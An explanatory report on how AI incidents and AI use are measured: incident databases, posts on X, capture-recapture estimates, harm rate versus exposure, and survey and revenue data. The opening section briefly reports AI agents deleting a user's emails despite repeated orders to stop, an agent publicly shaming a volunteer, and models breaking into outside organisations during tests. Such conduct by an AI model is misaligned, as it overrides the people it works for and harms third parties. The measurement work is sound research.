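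A cheap language model reduced the collected posts to 183,420 that might be relevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each one from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or higher, and these described 698 separate incidents. In one, an AI agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In the highest-scoring case, an agent wrote a blog post to shame a volunteer who had rejected its code.

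The AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of these incidents. Most did little lasting damage and would have made dull news, so journalists had little reason to report them.

The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more general discussion of scheming can't explain the whole increase. But several new AI agents came out during those months, and many more people may have been using them. Users may also have learned which screenshots attract attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention both possibilities and don't claim that models became more inclined to scheme.

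The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. Raising the cut-off to 6 would leave 182. Some of the screenshots may be fake, and it is often hard to tell a model that disobeyed from one that misunderstood. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the study probably missed most of what happens in hospitals, schools and government offices.

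Posts on X are still a useful addition because they have different flaws from news reports. Users can report an incident, such as a deleted folder, without an editor's approval. The two sources aren't fully independent, though, since journalists find stories on X and users post about what they read.

### How late the records arrive

Some incidents take months to become public because only the developer knows about them. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during faulty tests that went back to April. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest test.

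Some incidents take longer to enter a database because nobody notices them at first. The OECD's entries for 1 December 2026 include a leak of South Korean parole records, in which AI tools could uncover personal data that the Ministry of Justice had masked. The records had been exposed for over a year.

We often can't measure the delay. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to date each of their 1,901 incidents by when the harm began, but they couldn't find that date for 865 of them and had to use the database's incident date instead. Legal deadlines are much shorter. The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, although only to the authorities.

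If delays are fairly stable, an analyst can correct for them. Suppose that in past years a database had received 60% of each quarter's incidents by the end of the following quarter. If the latest quarter has 90 incidents at the same stage, the final figure will probably be about 150 (90/0.6). This correction fails when editors change how they collect incidents. A special search for old incidents, like the one in the Balkans, makes past delays look longer and leads the analyst to expect too many late arrivals.

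### Estimating what nobody recorded

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake without draining it. They catch some, tag them and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have tags, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. If few do, there must be many more fish. The method is called *capture-recapture*, and it works for any two lists of the same kind of thing. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula:

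estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

Suppose list A has 200 AI incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A contains 60 of list B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If the lists are independent, list A should also contain about 40% of all incidents, so the estimated total is 200 / 0.4, or 500. The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 210 that neither list recorded. With numbers this size, chance alone gives the estimate a typical error of about 40.

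#### Why two news-based lists give too low a figure

The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two news-based lists violate this assumption even if their editors work independently, because some stories are easier to find. Suppose there were 500 incidents, 100 prominent and 400 obscure. List A includes 80% of the prominent ones and 30% of the obscure ones, while List B includes 70% and 20%.

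| | Incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Obscure | 400 | 120 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 500 | 200 | 150 | 80 |

The lists are the same size as before, but they now share 80 incidents instead of 60. The formula gives 200 × 150 / 80, or 375, which is a quarter too low. The estimate implies 105 unseen incidents, less than half the true 230. Direct copying has the same effect as shared prominence, so the incidents that AIAAIC submitted to the AI Incident Database would also lower the estimate.

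If there were another 300 incidents that no journalist could have seen, such as failures that companies never disclosed, the true total would rise to 800. Neither list would change, so the estimate would stay at 375. At best, we can use two news-based lists to estimate how many incidents the news could have reported.

Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the analyst in the first example recognised only 45 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 500 to 667. Keeping records separate when in doubt, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, would therefore tend to make a capture-recapture estimate too high. Missed matches could partly offset the effect of shared news coverage, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

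#### More than two lists

With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) does this for people affected by the September 11 attacks and for Gulf War veterans, using a model that also allows some people to be harder to find than others. The model's estimates of the number of missing cases were higher than those in earlier studies, as we would expect from the example with prominent and obscure incidents.

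*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a problem closer to AI incidents, since several systems report deaths at sea but some incidents reach none of them. The model estimates the missing incidents separately for different groups, along with how many people died in them. AI incidents would need a similar model, because one database entry can describe a single victim and another hundreds. But such a model has to infer unreported incidents from reported ones. If the unreported incidents are of a completely different kind, adding more lists of the same type won't reveal them.

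Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues have already done much of the matching and released their data, so someone could now try it with the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Because all three rely on news, the result would best be read as a rough minimum, if the matching was good.

A news-based list and the posts from X would be closer to independent, but too few incidents might appear in both for a useful estimate. Suppose a database held 20 scheming incidents from the same five months. If 10 of them were among the 698 from X, the estimated total would be about 1,400. If only five were, it would be about 2,800, so rejecting five doubtful matches would double the estimate. Mandatory reports would make a better second list for serious incidents, because companies must file them whether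 or not journalists are interested, but the authorities would have to let someone match the confidential reports against the public databases.

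## Telling more harm from more use and more reporting

Even a complete list of AI incidents would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because a safer chatbot with ten times as many users can still do more harm in total. Real lists are also incomplete, so the number of incidents on them depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

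*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations or miles driven. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a year, one in a thousand causes harm, and a database records 2% of those. The database would gain 20 entries that year.

Suppose an incident database gains 20 reports about a chatbot one year and 120 the next, a sixfold increase. If use of the chatbot tripled and the probability that a harm is reported rose from 2% to 3%, those two changes account for a 4.5-fold increase. The remaining factor is 6/4.5, or about 1.33, so harm per use rose by a third. Total harm rose fourfold, which is serious, but a headline calling the chatbot six times as dangerous would be wrong.

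Anyone who has only the two counts has one equation with three unknowns. The same sixfold rise fits very different histories:

| Exposure | Reporting probability | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Six times as high |
| 3 times as high | 1.5 times as high | Up by a third |
| 6 times as high | No change | No change |
| 3 times as high | 3 times as high | Down by a third |
| 10 times as high | 1.5 times as high | Down by 60% |

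Settling which row is right requires figures for exposure and reporting from sources other than the incident data. Collecting more incidents wouldn't settle it. Any error in those figures causes an error in the estimated harm rate. If exposure had actually grown fourfold in the example, the harm rate wouldn't have risen.

A database that always picks up 2% of harmful events badly undercounts them but still gives a good estimate of their growth. For AI, however, a constant reporting rate is a strong assumption. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose by 55% in 2025. If use of AI doubled that year and the share of events reported didn't change, the number of harmful events per use fell by 22%. If use doubled but the share reported fell by a quarter because AI failures had stopped being news, harmful events per use rose slightly.

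### A method that allows for not knowing

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out a procedure for estimating harm and exposure separately. The procedure begins with a monitoring question that names the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. For example, "Are self-driving cars getting safer?" becomes how many incidents with injury or property damage occur per million miles that autonomous vehicles drive on US public roads in a calendar year.

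The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurement, such as official crash records.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as user numbers and surveys.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

We can't be more confident in the result than in the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases are mostly useful as a minimum estimate of harm, since the true amount can't be lower than what they have recorded.

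The researchers used the option to abstain when they examined whether facial recognition was leading US police to make more wrongful arrests. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in 2024, while federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over several years. State and local police do most of the searching, but nobody systematically collects their totals. The researchers consider abstaining useful because it identifies the missing data.

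If the evidence is good enough, the two trends put the question into one of four classes:

| Class | Harm rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or level |
| Mitigating | Falling or level | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or level | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or level |
| Unclassifiable | Too uncertain, or exposure is | Too uncertain, or the harm rate is |

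The names need some care. "Mitigating" sounds reassuring, but if exposure triples while the harm rate falls by a third, total harm doubles.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example is conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers wanted to know how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, included a chatbot encouraging these thoughts or failing to discourage them.

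They started with the databases, using a language model to find matching entries.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, full matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| of which individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| OECD's monitor, full matches | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| of which separate individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
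| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Most of the growth in the raw matches came from duplicates and from articles about chatbots in general. Counting victims instead of entries distorts the trend even more. The language model's estimate of the number of cases described in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 estimate came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot personas that promote harmful behaviour.

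No source measures exposure directly, so the researchers built an estimate:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start and 243 million at the end.
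3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week.
4. They added up the weeks, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of conversations each month by the share of bad responses. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

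Harm therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3, and the harm rate fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper prints this as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the fraction (3/1.7 is about 1.8), but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

#### Where the probabilities come from

The researchers assumed 95% ranges in which each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A program then drew random values many times based on these uncertainties and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% were Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

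With these inputs, about 82% of the draws are Mitigating and 14% are Escalating. In the other 4% or so, the harm rate changes by less than about 5%, which counts as flat. To account for doubt about the direction, the researchers subtract the share of draws in which the harm rate rises from the share in which it falls, and treat only the result, roughly 68%, as classifiable. They divide that 68% between Mitigating and Escalating in the original proportions and call the rest Unclassifiable.

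This is a cautious way to present a weak trend, but 58.6% is easy to misread. Under the researchers' assumptions, there is an 82% chance that the harm rate clearly fell.

### Many inputs, one source

The case combines user numbers, web traffic, the American share of users, the frequency of relevant conversations and ratings of chatbot responses. That looks like a lot of evidence, but most of it drops out of the harm rate:

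harm rate = (users × 0.15% × share of bad responses) / (users × 0.15%)

If the user numbers are double the true numbers, the estimates of harm and exposure are also doubled, so their ratio stays the same. That ratio is the share of bad responses, which was 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025. User growth still lowers the 2025 figure a little, because there were more users late in the year, when the responses were better. With the same number of users every month, the 2025 figure would be about 40%.

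So the fall in the harm rate rests almost entirely on the response ratings. Both the ratings and the 0.15% come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its chatbot has become safer, and the researchers had to assume that its results apply to every other company's chatbot.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably too high. A response can also fall short of OpenAI's rules without encouraging anyone to harm themselves.

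A bias that inflated both years' figures equally would cancel out, but responses to hard test cases and to ordinary conversations may improve at different rates. The size of the improvement also depends on which of OpenAI's tests we use. On the main automated test, bad responses fell from 23% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 9% for the October version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests of the same versions. Bad responses fell from about 13% to 7% on one and from about 20% to 11% on the other.

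The 60% for earlier models is even less certain. OpenAI gave some results only as charts or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Clinicians who compared responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. In the worked case, bad responses fall from 60% to 8%, a drop of 87%.

If we use the clinicians' figure and keep the monthly usage figures, the harm rate for 2025 falls by between 19% and 29%, depending on how good the August model was. With the case's own inputs, it falls by about 45%. The rate falls either way, and OpenAI also estimated a 65% reduction in bad responses in real use. But all of these results come from one company.

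The simulation doesn't reflect this problem. It draws harm and exposure independently, although both rely on the same user numbers and would share any error in them. The result depends on how wrong the response ratings could be. The chance of a clear fall would be about 97% if each year's harm rate could be off by a factor of 1.5, and about 75% if each could be off by a factor of three. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to tell which of these error ranges is more realistic.

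The incident databases don't provide much of a check. Individual cases tripled in both, as did exposure, so the harm rate would have been flat if reporting had stayed constant. If the harm rate fell to 0.55 of its earlier level, each case must have become 1.8 times as likely to be reported, which is believable after a year of widely covered lawsuits. But these are counts of one to six, the two databases may contain some of the same cases, and a suicide is a different event from a bad response. The researchers' own search procedure calls for abstaining when either year has fewer than three matches, yet they describe the database figures as consistent with their estimate that total harm rose.

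Yearly totals also don't show changes within the year. The same inputs imply roughly 600,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 but about 130,000 in December. If the ratings are right, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but had fallen steeply by the end of the year. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

An outside group could run the old and new models on the same ordinary conversations and have clinicians rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would improve the estimate far more than better user numbers would, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how the models' answers differ in quality.

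### Self-driving cars, where the records are better

US law requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, so data on harm and exposure can come from separate sources. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counts 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused only property damage. It estimates that autonomous vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the classifier assigns 91% to the "Mitigating" category.

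The mileage is the least certain part of the calculation. For 2025, the researchers had to scale up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, without knowing its share of the total. One source implied 49% and another 68%, so they used the average. A 68% share would put the 2025 total at about 137 million miles and the crash rate at 7.5 per million miles. A 49% share would give about 234 million miles and a rate of 4.4. Both rates are below the 2024 rate, so the estimated rate falls with either share.

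Official crash records also make it possible to test an incident database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows methods from disease surveillance, where officials are used to cases that arrive late or never. The researchers propose three corrections to raw incident counts. They allow for late reports, divide by a measure of exposure, and use Google search interest to remove swings in media attention. They then assign each month to one of six phases:

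- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning that harm persists at a high level
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

For self-driving cars, the researchers compared the AI Incident Database with collision reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the department recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, which rose to at most 0.20 after allowing for delay. When they sorted the months into phases using each source separately, the phases matched 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

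The comparison is not quite fair because the two sources count different incidents. The database includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, but leaves out minor collisions that the department records. Even so, someone who had only the database could easily have assumed that a month with little news coverage was a month with few crashes.

The researchers divided the number of incidents by miles driven and found that the rate fell while the raw count stayed flat. They take this as a sign that growing use explains the incidents better than growing danger does. But the decline is weak evidence, because a trend that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant.

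They conclude that statistics alone can't determine the phase, so experts should judge it using incident data and their knowledge of the technology. As a demonstration, they read the database's reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in California in 2022, and Cruise's exit in 2023. These events mark changes in exposure more than changes in safety. The researchers also already knew how the industry had developed, so the test wasn't blind.

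#### Deepfakes without a denominator

The second public-health case concerns deepfakes, for which nobody has a measure of use like miles driven. The researchers instead estimated use from the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that users had given eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They gave older stars less weight and adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake".

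The adjusted series jumps in March 2022 and stays high for the remaining 43 months. Raw incident counts didn't surge until 2023, so the adjustment makes the apparent turning point about a year earlier. The result held when the researchers varied several settings, such as how quickly old stars lose weight.

Those tests don't address whether GitHub stars measure exposure. A programmer may star a tool and never use it, while thousands of people make deepfakes with a phone app that isn't on GitHub. If use through such apps grew faster than stars did, the adjusted series would show deepfakes becoming more dangerous when people were only making more of them. Adjusting for searches has a similar problem. People also search for deepfakes when deepfakes do more harm, so the adjustment may remove some of the change it is supposed to reveal.

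The final label also comes from the researchers' judgement rather than from the data. The six-phase rules classify the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers call it "endemic and unmitigated" in their main text because no intervention has been shown to reduce the underlying risk. Their label may be the better description.

### An index of incidents per use

Insurers would like a figure for AI comparable to road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate one for frontier AI. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

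Their incident index averages the growth of four series:

- relevant entries in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's disclosures, which include notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, its own moderation decisions, and its reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and its reports to the same centre
- lawsuits over generative AI, mostly in the United States

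The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on model access, with spending given double weight. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

The researchers tested this by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, though these aren't independent tests because they reuse the same nine series. The ratio rose sharply in the one exception, which left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. Only company disclosures then remained in the incident index, which grew 146-fold.

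Trout and colleagues reasonably attribute this mostly to missing data for 2023, but that gap also means the company disclosures provide little reliable information about the change since then. Most of the evidence for the fall comes from news-based incidents, which roughly doubled, and lawsuits, which roughly tripled.

The index doesn't correct for reporting either. If nothing else changed, the probability that an incident is reported would have to fall about fivefold to explain the whole decline. Errors in measuring usage could explain part of it, though. Newer models generate far more text while they reason, and Google runs AI on ordinary searches, so the amount of text can grow much faster than the opportunities for harm. If the usage index exaggerates growth by a factor of two, the reporting probability would only need to fall by a factor of 2.6. The researchers suspect that the database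 is missing a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine.

Only one of their comparisons uses harm and usage figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. These figures are better matched than news stories and corporate spending, but moderation figures also rise when a company looks harder for violations, and they include harm that the company prevented.

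A falling ratio can also hide worse incidents. In 2022 a chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. An index that counts each of these once would miss the increase in severity. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe even as incidents per use decline.

### Why deliberate misuse is harder

Somebody usually records miles driven and conversations held, whether or not anything goes wrong. For misuse, the natural measure of exposure is the number of attempted attacks, but criminals don't publish that number, and victims rarely notice or report failed attempts.

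The researchers ran into this problem when they applied their monitoring framework to AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. They used yearly reports by Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles breach data from investigators and police. Breaches fell from 117 to 50 among large financial organisations but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and changes in who contributed data. In the later year, about 96% of the recorded incidents at large organisations were successful breaches, almost certainly because companies deal with failed attacks internally. No source recorded which attacks used AI, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated ones did. They left the trend unclassified.

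Investment scams that use deepfakes raise a different difficulty, because the harm rate depends on how exposure is defined. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. If exposure means the number of adults who use the internet, which has barely changed, the harm rate rose by about half and would count as Escalating. If it means the number of attempted scams, and that number tripled, the harm rate fell by about half and would count as Mitigating.

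Complaints are also a poor measure of harm. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 investment-fraud complaints mentioned AI, and victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it. The researchers thought attempts were probably growing faster than losses, but didn't trust the data enough to classify this trend either.

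Even if the harm rate for misuse has reliably fallen, the number of victims may have risen. Suppose scammers make a million attempts and succeed in 1% of them, and then AI lets them make ten million at a success rate of 0.3%. The harm rate has fallen by 70%, but the number of victims has tripled from 10,000 to 30,000. Each attempt takes less work with AI, so scammers can tolerate a lower success rate. Victims per thousand residents would be a better measure of how fraud affects the public. A regular survey could estimate it without counting attempts, but wouldn't show how much of the fraud involved AI.

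## What deployment data can and cannot show

Deployment data record who uses AI, how much they use it and what they get done with it. Analysts need them to measure exposure and to check whether AI systems that score better on tests are also more useful in practice. A figure can suit one purpose and not the other. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week is exposed to its mistakes, but this use doesn't show that the chatbot can do a programmer's job.

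### Users

OpenAI announces the number of weekly ChatGPT users whenever it chooses. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) lists the announcements in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. Growth then slowed, and reaching 1.2 billion took about another year.

This slowdown is weak evidence about demand. User counts saturate much as benchmarks do, because the number of people online is limited. They also don't capture increased use by existing users, since someone who sends one message a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

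Definitions also change between announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI reported over 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, over 9 million business users. In December it reported over 100 million paying customers, a figure that combines the two groups. The increase was therefore about 70% rather than a doubling.

TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that OpenAI reports weekly users while its competitors report monthly ones. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, but if only half of them open it in a given week, the app has 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has also used "billion users" in two senses. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, executives had earlier claimed a billion users for OpenAI's models across other companies' products, and did not claim a billion for ChatGPT itself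 until August 2026.

### Revenue

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. If customers pay more for AI, it is probably doing something more useful for them.

AI companies usually announce a run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the past year's revenue. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. Both figures can be right because Anthropic sold far more in December than in January.

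Outsiders could check Anthropic's run rates once it published its accounts before its stock-market listing in November 2026. The quarterly figures below come from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue times four | Run rates announced or leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | About $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion by 6 April |
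| April to June | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | Over $47 billion in May |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | Over $65 billion in July |

The accounts largely support the run rates, but they also show a slowdown that the run rates didn't. Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. If July's revenue was a twelfth of $65 billion, revenue in August and September averaged an annual rate of about $69 billion, so growth was quite slow after July. The July figure came from unnamed sources, so this is only a rough estimate.

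Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. In the spring, Todd had doubted that Anthropic could get enough computing power to keep growing as fast. We can't tell from revenue figures alone whether customers wanted less or Anthropic couldn't supply more.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so most of its recent figures come from leaks. In late September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annualized revenue was almost $70 billion, up 70% since the start of the third quarter. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) cited a person who said OpenAI had told investors that its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion.

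There are at least two explanations for the $20 billion gap. Reuters' source attributed it to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports that investors had taken an August estimate of $40 billion and added 70%. Confusingly, $70 billion is also OpenAI's projection for the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

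The lower figure fits the other data better, at least on OpenAI's own accounting. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, which is about $27 billion a year. If its run rate was slightly above that at the start of July, 70% growth would bring it to about $50 billion by the end of September. Adding 70% to the August estimate gives $68 billion, but that counts the growth between July and August twice.

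User counts and revenue can give very different impressions of how fast AI use is growing. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third between February and the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI's revenue run rate rose 2.5-fold between the start of the year and September.

### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until October 2025, it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". In November, it changed the wording to "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the adoption rate jumping from about 10% to 17%. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), gives a rate of 18% for November to January.

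Because the survey's wording changed, a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November. Very little of the jump in reported adoption can be real growth. Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that adoption had been rising by 4.4 percentage points a year under the old wording, or about 0.7 points in two months. Reading the whole jump as growth would imply that adoption was rising by more than 40 points a year.

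#### Joining the old and new figures

When the wording of a survey question changes, the best way to connect the old and new results is to ask both versions for a while, ideally each to a randomly chosen half of the sample. The difference between the halves then shows the effect of the wording. Without an overlap, an analyst has to estimate what results the old question would have produced in November.

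EIG, a think tank, reports 4.6% for the start of 2024 and 10% for September 2025 under the old question wording, and 17.3% for November under the new wording. Two months of growth would bring the September figure to 10.7% by November, so the new wording therefore raised the result by 6.6 percentage points, or a factor of 1.62. An analyst can correct the older figures by adding 6.6 points or multiplying by 1.62.

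| Method | Estimated use in any business function, early 2024 | Growth to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the change of wording | 4.6% | 3.8 times |
| Multiply old figures by 1.62 | 7.4% | 2.3 times |
| Add 6.6 points to old figures | 11.2% | 1.5 times |

Multiplying assumes that AI use in functions such as marketing and accounting grew in step with its use in production. Adding assumes that the share of firms using AI only outside production didn't grow, which is hard to believe when chatbots were spreading quickly. Multiplying is probably the better guess, but use outside production could also have grown faster than use in production. A careful chart would leave a visible gap between the two series, as Poleg's does, and show growth only within each.

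Borrowing the ratio from another survey is riskier. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed calculated that if the European pattern held in the United States, the October figure of 10% would mean that about 45% of American firms used AI for some purpose. When asked the new question, 17% of firms reported doing so. One likely reason for the gap is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses that a general question misses.

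Adoption has grown modestly since the change. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The working paper found that 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which was slightly too optimistic. Firms' plans were more accurate at the start of 2025, when about 9% planned to use AI within six months and adoption by the end of June was in line with that, according to a Federal Reserve (2026) note.

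#### Who counts as one firm

Most firms are small, so a survey that counts every firm equally mostly describes small firms. The working paper's adoption rate was 18% when firms counted equally and 32% when they were weighted by number of employees. That means 32% of employees worked for a firm that used AI somewhere, although many of them may never have used it themselves.

The AI Index's business survey, run with McKinsey, found that 88% of organisations used AI. The Census Bureau found 37% even among firms with at least 250 employees, so company size explains only part of the difference. Managers whose companies have AI projects may also be more willing to answer a consultancy's questions about AI, and the Census Bureau's question about use in the last two weeks is stricter than one about use in general.

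These details have already misled researchers. Before the wording changed, surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% used AI at work, while the Census Bureau found that only 5% to 7% of firms used it. Several early papers concluded that firms were slow to adopt AI. The St. Louis Fed now attributes most of the apparent contradiction to the Census Bureau's narrow question.

### What AI companies publish about their users

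AI companies can observe what people do with their products, which outsiders cannot do through surveys. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Anthropic publishes similar studies, in which its model Claude sorts a sample of conversations by type of work.

Language models sort the conversations because there are too many for people to read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. But a small error rate can distort the results, especially for rare uses. Suppose 5% of conversations are about legal problems, and a model recognises 90% of those but also wrongly labels 5% of other conversations as legal. It will report a share of 9.25%, almost twice the true one. If the true share then doubles to 10%, the reported share rises only to 13.5%, so a 100% increase looks like a 46% increase.

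Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second period, that is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10%. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of conversations by hand, and repeat this whenever the company switches to a new sorting model.

Which conversations a study samples matters as much as how it classifies them. OpenAI's study covers only individual plans, so a programmer's work disappears from the data when her employer buys her a business account. If many employers do this, professional use could appear to shrink while it is growing rapidly. Such studies also can't show whether anyone used the answer, since a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT may have had the same conversation as one who deletes it.

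### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to test whether AI's abilities lead to useful output, because programmers' tools record each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

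Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced much more of everything, but the gains shrank at each stage:

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
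| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Someone who counted commits would report a 180% increase in productivity, while someone who counted releases would report 30%.

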